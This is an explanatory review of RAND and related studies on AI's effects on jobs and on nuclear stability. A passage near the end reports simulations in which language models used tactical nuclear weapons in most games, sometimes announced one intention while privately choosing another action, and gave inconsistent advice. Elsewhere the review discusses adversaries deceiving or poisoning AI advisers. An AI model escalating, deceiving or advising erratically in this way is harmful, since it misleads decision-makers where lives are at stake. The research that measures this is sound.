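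This fits poorly with Osoba and Welser's framework. A customer on the phone expects an immediate answer, so under the framework the work has short response times and should be less exposed to automation than accounting.

Accountants have done better than the framework suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of accountants and auditors will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034. Employers also seem to be short of them. *Accounting talent shortage surges* (Cohn, 2026) reported that companies had an average of 17 open accounting and finance roles, up from five in 2025 and two in 2024. Vacancies can result from a lack of applicants as well as from rising demand, but this many would be unlikely if employers were replacing accountants on a large scale.

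The outlook is worse for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose employment is projected to fall 6% between 2025 and 2035. The framework's argument may hold for routine bookkeeping but not for accountants, who also advise clients and take responsibility for the accounts they sign. Arntz and her colleagues had similarly argued against treating everyone in an occupation alike.

In programming, there is a large gap between exposure and expected job losses. Anthropic estimates from its usage data that AI could automate nearly 75% of programming tasks, according to Broady and colleagues, and Spotify has announced that most of its developers now only need to review code that AI writes. The framework accounts for this exposure fairly well, because programmers often have days to finish a task and can test the result. But the government projects 7% growth in computer and mathematical jobs by 2035,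 partly because employers will need people to build AI systems. Neither of Osoba and Welser's scales measures this demand for workers.

Evidence on white-collar hiring is more worrying for young people. According to HR Dive, a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by contrast, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Both findings can be true, because graduates who aren't hired may return to university or stop looking for work, and so not count as unemployed.

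It is less clear that AI caused the slowdown. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They thought rising interest rates fitted the timing better. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI started the decline, but a weaker one to the claim that AI has since prolonged it.

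In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect. They provide a fairer test than most groups of occupations because the bureau chose them without knowing what would happen over the following months. Their total employment fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while American employment as a whole grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, who benefited from growth in healthcare, employment in the group fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row. This looks like an early and so far small effect of AI.

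OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* tries to predict job losses better by considering exposure, whether the work needs a human, and whether customers would buy more of it if it became cheaper. According to Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, the framework puts 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term. OpenAI has an interest in a reassuring answer, but the two questions it adds to exposure are good ones, because Osoba and Welser's scales concern only whether a machine could do the job, and the bank tellers kept their jobs because of demand.

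### Basic income and RAND's other work on jobs

Osoba and Welser were open to a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. A government could use it to protect people without predicting which occupations will shrink. Such predictions have a poor record even outside AI. Anthropic noted that a prominent study rated about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of them had healthy employment growth. The main drawback of a basic income is the cost, since most of the money would go to people who still have jobs.

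Their paper continues RAND's long history of work on technology and employment. In 1966 Paul Armer wrote *Computer Aspects of Technological Change, Automation, and Economic Progress* for a national commission that Congress had created amid fears of automation. Armer correctly expected computers to become much faster, cheaper and more widely available, but mass unemployment did not follow.

Karoly and Panis looked 10 to 15 years ahead in *The 21st Century at Work* (2004), written for the US Department of Labor. They treated technology as one of three forces on the workforce, along with demographic change and globalisation, and expected employers to want more highly skilled workers who kept learning throughout their careers. Zaber, Karoly and Whipkey (2019) argued in *Reimagining the Workforce Development and Employment System for the 21st Century and Beyond* that American institutions had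 not adapted, and that most were still designed for people who study first, then work, then retire. They wanted to make it easier to retrain in mid-career. This is a more conventional remedy than basic income, and it works only if there are jobs to retrain for.

RAND's later studies use much more data than the 2017 exercise. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Sytsma and Sousa, 2023) compared about 18,000 descriptions of work tasks with 8 million American patents from 1976 to 2020, and rated occupations as more exposed the more closely their tasks matched the patents. Jobs with a lot of routine mental work, such as proofreading and debt collection, were almost always the most exposed.

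Sytsma and Sousa also found that an increase in exposure to language-processing technology was associated with 56% higher employment in the least routine jobs and 16% lower employment in the most routine ones. This supports the chaos half of Osoba and Welser's framework, since routine jobs tend to be low in chaos. But the finding is a correlation, and the patent data end two years before ChatGPT's release.

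In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) built an economic model and used it to test 81 combinations of policies in thousands of simulated futures, varying how fast automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. The model separates automation that replaces workers from improvements to processes that machines already run. All the best-performing combinations included strong incentives for those improvements, whether the aim was growth or less inequality. Sytsma therefore suggested encouraging these improvements while moderately restraining the replacement of workers, but noted that researchers still need better ways to tell the two apart in real companies.

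## Nuclear and military AI: workshops, a targeting model and interviews

In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn asked whether AI could make nuclear war more or less likely by 2040, even if no machine ever controlled a weapon. Osoba and Welser had worried that an adversary could mislead a surveillance system by feeding it false data. Geist and Lohn considered the same weakness in systems where a mistake could lead to a nuclear attack.

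### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means threatening retaliation to dissuade an adversary from attacking a state or its allies. It depends on a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that a state expects will survive an attack so that it can retaliate. More accurate weapons have made missiles in fixed silos easier to destroy, so nuclear states have also put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are harder to find.

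Strategic stability exists when rivals have no significant incentive to provoke or attack each other. It is hard to maintain because a measure that prevents one kind of war can make another more likely. For example, the threat of massive, automatic retaliation discourages a surprise attack, but in a crisis it could turn an accident into a war.

*Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018), a short version of their argument, added that a state must also assure its allies that it will defend them and reassure its adversaries that it won't attack unprovoked. These aims conflict too. The British defence minister Denis Healey thought America needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans. The United States built a huge arsenal to convince its allies, and Soviet leaders feared it was preparing to strike first.

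AI could upset this balance without making a nuclear war winnable. It would only have to make a state doubt that it could retaliate.

### Three workshops in 2017

The paper's workshops brought together different mixes of people:

| Date | Place | Participants | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Santa Monica | 16 | Many were RAND researchers in nuclear or AI fields |
| 25 May | San Francisco | 19 | Seven from AI, five from national security, three from both, four from neither |
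| 9 June | Arlington, Virginia | 15 | Eight focused on nuclear issues, five on AI (mostly policy), two on military procurement |

The first group worked through future conflicts, assuming that geopolitics is easier to predict than AI. In one scenario, the New START treaty limiting American and Russian weapons collapsed, and in another, China reached nuclear parity with both countries. The assumption has held up fairly well so far. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and arms control now has to deal with three nuclear "peers".

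The second group discussed whether AI could find a rival's missiles or advise leaders in a crisis. The third, which included officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, considered how to respond.

Geist and Lohn don't name the participants or report any probabilities. Participants agreed that AI could seriously undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but a reader can't tell whether they thought the chance of this was 5% or 50%. Geist and Lohn also acknowledge that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented people who thought AI would change little.

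The participants considered four futures for AI. Progress might level off, continue in small steps, jump suddenly while leaving AI worse than people at some things, or produce a superintelligence far beyond human ability. Geist and Lohn concentrated on small steps and a limited jump, which they thought would have much the same effect on nuclear security by 2040. They sorted opinions about that effect into three camps:

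- **Complacents** thought that the tasks most likely to upset the nuclear balance would be too hard even for advanced AI, because there is too little data and decoys are too effective.
- **Alarmists** thought that AI would make nuclear forces vulnerable, or at least convince states that it had. Some would never let an algorithm take any part in a nuclear decision.
- **Subversionists** thought that adversaries would be able to trick AI. This could improve stability if it let a state hide its missiles, or damage it if an attacker expected to fool a warning system.

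In San Francisco, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent machine-learning expert disagreed, because most learning systems are easy to manipulate.

Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they thought it would either save or destroy humanity, a decision that has held up poorly. Their reason applies only after superintelligence arrives. Before then, a state might fear that a rival is about to build it, and that fear could be as destabilising as the fear of losing a second-strike force.

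By 2026 others were taking the possibility more seriously. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warned that self-improving AI was likely soon and would increase the risk of catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) used the prospect of AI escaping human control as one of its two main ways of analysing global risk. The omission matters less for Geist and Lohn's two detailed cases, which only require AI that is useful and fallible.

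### Finding mobile missile launchers

The first case is about whether AI could help a state find and destroy a rival's mobile launchers. Image recognition solves only part of the problem, because a launcher can keep moving after a sensor has spotted it. If it travels at speed $v$ in any direction, then after time $t$ it could be anywhere in a circle of area $\pi(vt)^2$. If each weapon destroys launchers within a distance $r$, the number of weapons needed to cover the circle is at least

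$$N = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

The area therefore grows with the square of the time. For an invented launcher that travels at 30 km/h, and weapons that destroy launchers within 3 km:

| Time since last seen | Farthest distance travelled | Area to cover | Fewest weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 km | 3 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 707 km² | 25 |

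An attacker would usually need more than this, because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. But a launcher that has to stay on roads can't reach the whole area.

Geist and Lohn reported similar results from a RAND model. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton Trident warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to cover one launcher. One or two cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby, and with a flight time of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. Better image recognition can't replace being close, but updating a weapon's target in flight would help, because what matters is the time since the last update.

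The model, by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, was unpublished, so outsiders can't check its assumptions, which strongly affect the results. In the formula above, doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the number of weapons. But the main conclusion, that attackers must be close, doesn't depend on the exact figures. Geist and Lohn concluded from this that rivals could agree not to station suitable weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, and could verify the agreement.

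They were more worried about a tracking system that rivals merely believed to work. A state that expects to lose its missiles may build more of them, or use them before an attack arrives. Russia, for example, had become anxious about its mobile launchers and was investing again in large silo-based missiles. These might not survive an attack, so Russian leaders would be under pressure to launch them early. In 2015 Russia also revealed Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that was probably meant as a last resort for retaliation, though Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

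In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green agreed about perceptions but doubted that AI would make a disarming attack much more feasible. An attacker must find, track and hit every launcher at nearly the same time, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would have only a 36% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99%, at least one launcher would survive nearly a fifth of the time.

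Submarines are even harder targets, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Cheap underwater drones have short sensor range, limited endurance and poor communications, and the submarine's defenders can jam, deceive or destroy them. These arguments make a successful disarming strike look unlikely, but they may not reassure a frightened government.

Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, written for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. They thought a rival's investment in AI, even outside its nuclear forces, could make a state feel insecure before anyone had deployed the technology. SIPRI had held events in Beijing, Colombo and Seoul as well as in Europe and New York. This makes its agreement with RAND more valuable, because a workshop held in the United States is a poor way to learn what other countries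 fear. Boulanin and colleagues also found it hard to imagine AI triggering nuclear use without political tension and poor communication.

Geist later put more weight on deception in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He argued that AI could help states hide and mislead as well as search, and so might increase uncertainty in war. This argument is close to the Subversionists' position, and it makes it less plausible that every missile will someday be visible.

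### AI as a trusted adviser

A decision support system is software that advises a human decision-maker but does not act itself. Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to let AI control its launchers, but a system that only advised leaders could still affect whether they escalate a conflict. They thought that by 2040 AI might play parts of war games better than any person, and that commanders would then trust its suggestions at least as much as a human adviser's. Some participants could imagine leaders allowing this and others couldn't, a difference that seemed to be generational.

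Such trust could be unearned, because success at planning car journeys or winning games is weak evidence of good judgement in a nuclear crisis. No two states have fought a nuclear war from which a system could learn, though simulations and exercises might help. Geist and Lohn pointed out that human advisers lack real experience too, so missing data alone is not a strong reason to prefer them.

Deception is a better reason for caution, because in war an adversary wants the AI to fail, unlike when someone asks it for directions and everyone involved wants it to succeed. The adversary might hack the system, corrupt its training data or, without access to it, stage events that it will misread even when fully trained. An adversary that believes it can fool the AI adviser, even wrongly, might also feel safer striking first. Testing reduces the danger only from tricks that the testers think of.

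Horowitz and colleagues described VRYAN, a program the KGB developed to determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, so the program misled the leaders by reinforcing those fears. This contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise.

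They also described a case of automation bias in combat. In 2003, during the Iraq War, American operators of Patriot air defence systems trusted incorrect signals and shot down two friendly aircraft. People made the final decision to fire both times. Launching a nuclear weapon is a far less routine decision, but the case is strong evidence that human approval alone doesn't prevent a machine's mistake from killing people.

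### How AI might reduce the risk

The workshops also produced some hopeful ideas. More reliable early warning would make false alarms like the one Petrov faced less likely. Geist and Lohn thought this could let states keep a credible threat of retaliation with less danger of an accident. But a state confident that it could predict its rival's response might take more risks.

Horowitz and colleagues were more cautious about predicting attacks. There is no data on how a state behaves just before a surprise nuclear attack, and a state preparing to retaliate may look much like one preparing to strike first. Software could flag unusual activity but would have difficulty explaining it. They suggested that a warning system should show what its sensors measured. Petrov's screen displayed a missile strike warning, although the satellite had only detected a flash. A message that reported only the flash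 would have been easier to doubt, but it would also have taken longer to interpret.

AI might help verify treaties. One subgroup in Arlington suggested that an AI system could itself be the arms control regime, monitoring compliance and judging violations without human input. This seems optimistic, since a state could reject a judgement against it.

Another proposal was to share the algorithm that advises on escalation. Each side could then see which actions the other's algorithm would treat as dangerous, making miscalculation less likely. A rival might use this knowledge to fool the system, but Geist and Lohn replied that designers should already assume an enemy will obtain it. This is a good answer to worries about secrecy, but it doesn't address another risk they recognised, that a rival could use the algorithm to find out how far it can go without provoking a response.

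A few scholars have gone further and argued for automating retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 argument that the United States may need an AI-based response system to preserve deterrence. The Soviet Union considered a similar system but seems to have chosen Perimeter, which would pass launch authority to officers if an attack cut off their leaders. According to Horowitz and colleagues, former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch after an ambiguous warning. Automation can therefore give leaders more time to decide, but a fault in a fully automatic system could start a nuclear war.

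Participants agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI gained a new ability, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Over time, a system might become more reliable than the people it replaced.

### Human control and AI war games by 2026

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Seven of the nine nuclear states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made similar statements, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But Perry World House notes that governments have not made formal commitments, and the Arms Control Association notes that they have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

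The principle of human control also does little to reduce the risks of the AI adviser that Geist and Lohn describe, because a person would still make the final decision, just as operators were still in control of the Patriot system.

In September 2026, a group of American and Chinese experts proposed further steps, including treating nuclear systems as a red line and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. A hotline could help if AI interfered with a nuclear command network and a government had only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible.

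Researchers can now also test how AI advisers might behave, which RAND's participants could only imagine. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

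Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline.

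These results are worrying, but they don't show that the same models would advise a president to use nuclear weapons. The models were playing a game with winners and losers, no lives were at stake, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

Jensen and colleagues found less aggression when they asked models for one recommendation at a time. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons more than 1.9% of the time.

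Inconsistency is the more troubling result for a model used as an adviser. When the researchers asked each question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. They had shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows answers to vary, so a more carefully configured adviser might be more consistent. Still, a leader who asked twice and got different answers would have good reason not to rely on either.

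For high-risk uses of AI, including systems close to nuclear decisions, the Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, records of what a system did and tests of how people use it. These measures suit an AI that advises decision-makers better than a promise of human control does, because they cover the AI's advice as well as the launch. The Federation's report draws on workshops with more than 300 people, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, paid for the report.

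How AI will affect nuclear risk remains unsettled, even after larger workshops. RAND returned to military AI with *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government. One of its main findings was "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects.

### Controlling AI through chips

Most of RAND's participants doubted that states could apply arms control to AI itself. Some thought it would require extreme measures, such as interning AI researchers. But several AI researchers in San Francisco saw a possible way. They expected talent to become less scarce and real training data less important, leaving hardware as the main constraint. Since only a few factories made the necessary chips, governments might be able to control AI by controlling the chip supply. Geist and Lohn report that many other participants were sceptical.

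The idea became policy in a different form in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The researchers were right that chips would be a useful point of control, but the United States imposed the restrictions to hold back a rival, whereas arms control would bind both countries. The restrictions have not stopped China from developing advanced AI, and four of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested were Chinese.

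### The Pentagon's readiness for AI

RAND's largest military AI study of the period, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), assessed whether the Pentagon could build or buy AI, test it and use it widely. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center sponsored the work in response to a request from Congress. The researchers, who included Geist and Alkire, conducted 68 interviews in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in academia.

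They found the Pentagon "significantly challenged" in every area they examined. It had given the centre a mandate to spread AI across the department without enough authority or resources to succeed. Testing methods were nowhere near good enough to ensure AI was safe, especially in critical systems. The interviews are better evidence than the nuclear workshops because officials were describing organisations they knew, although some may have hoped the study would win them more money.
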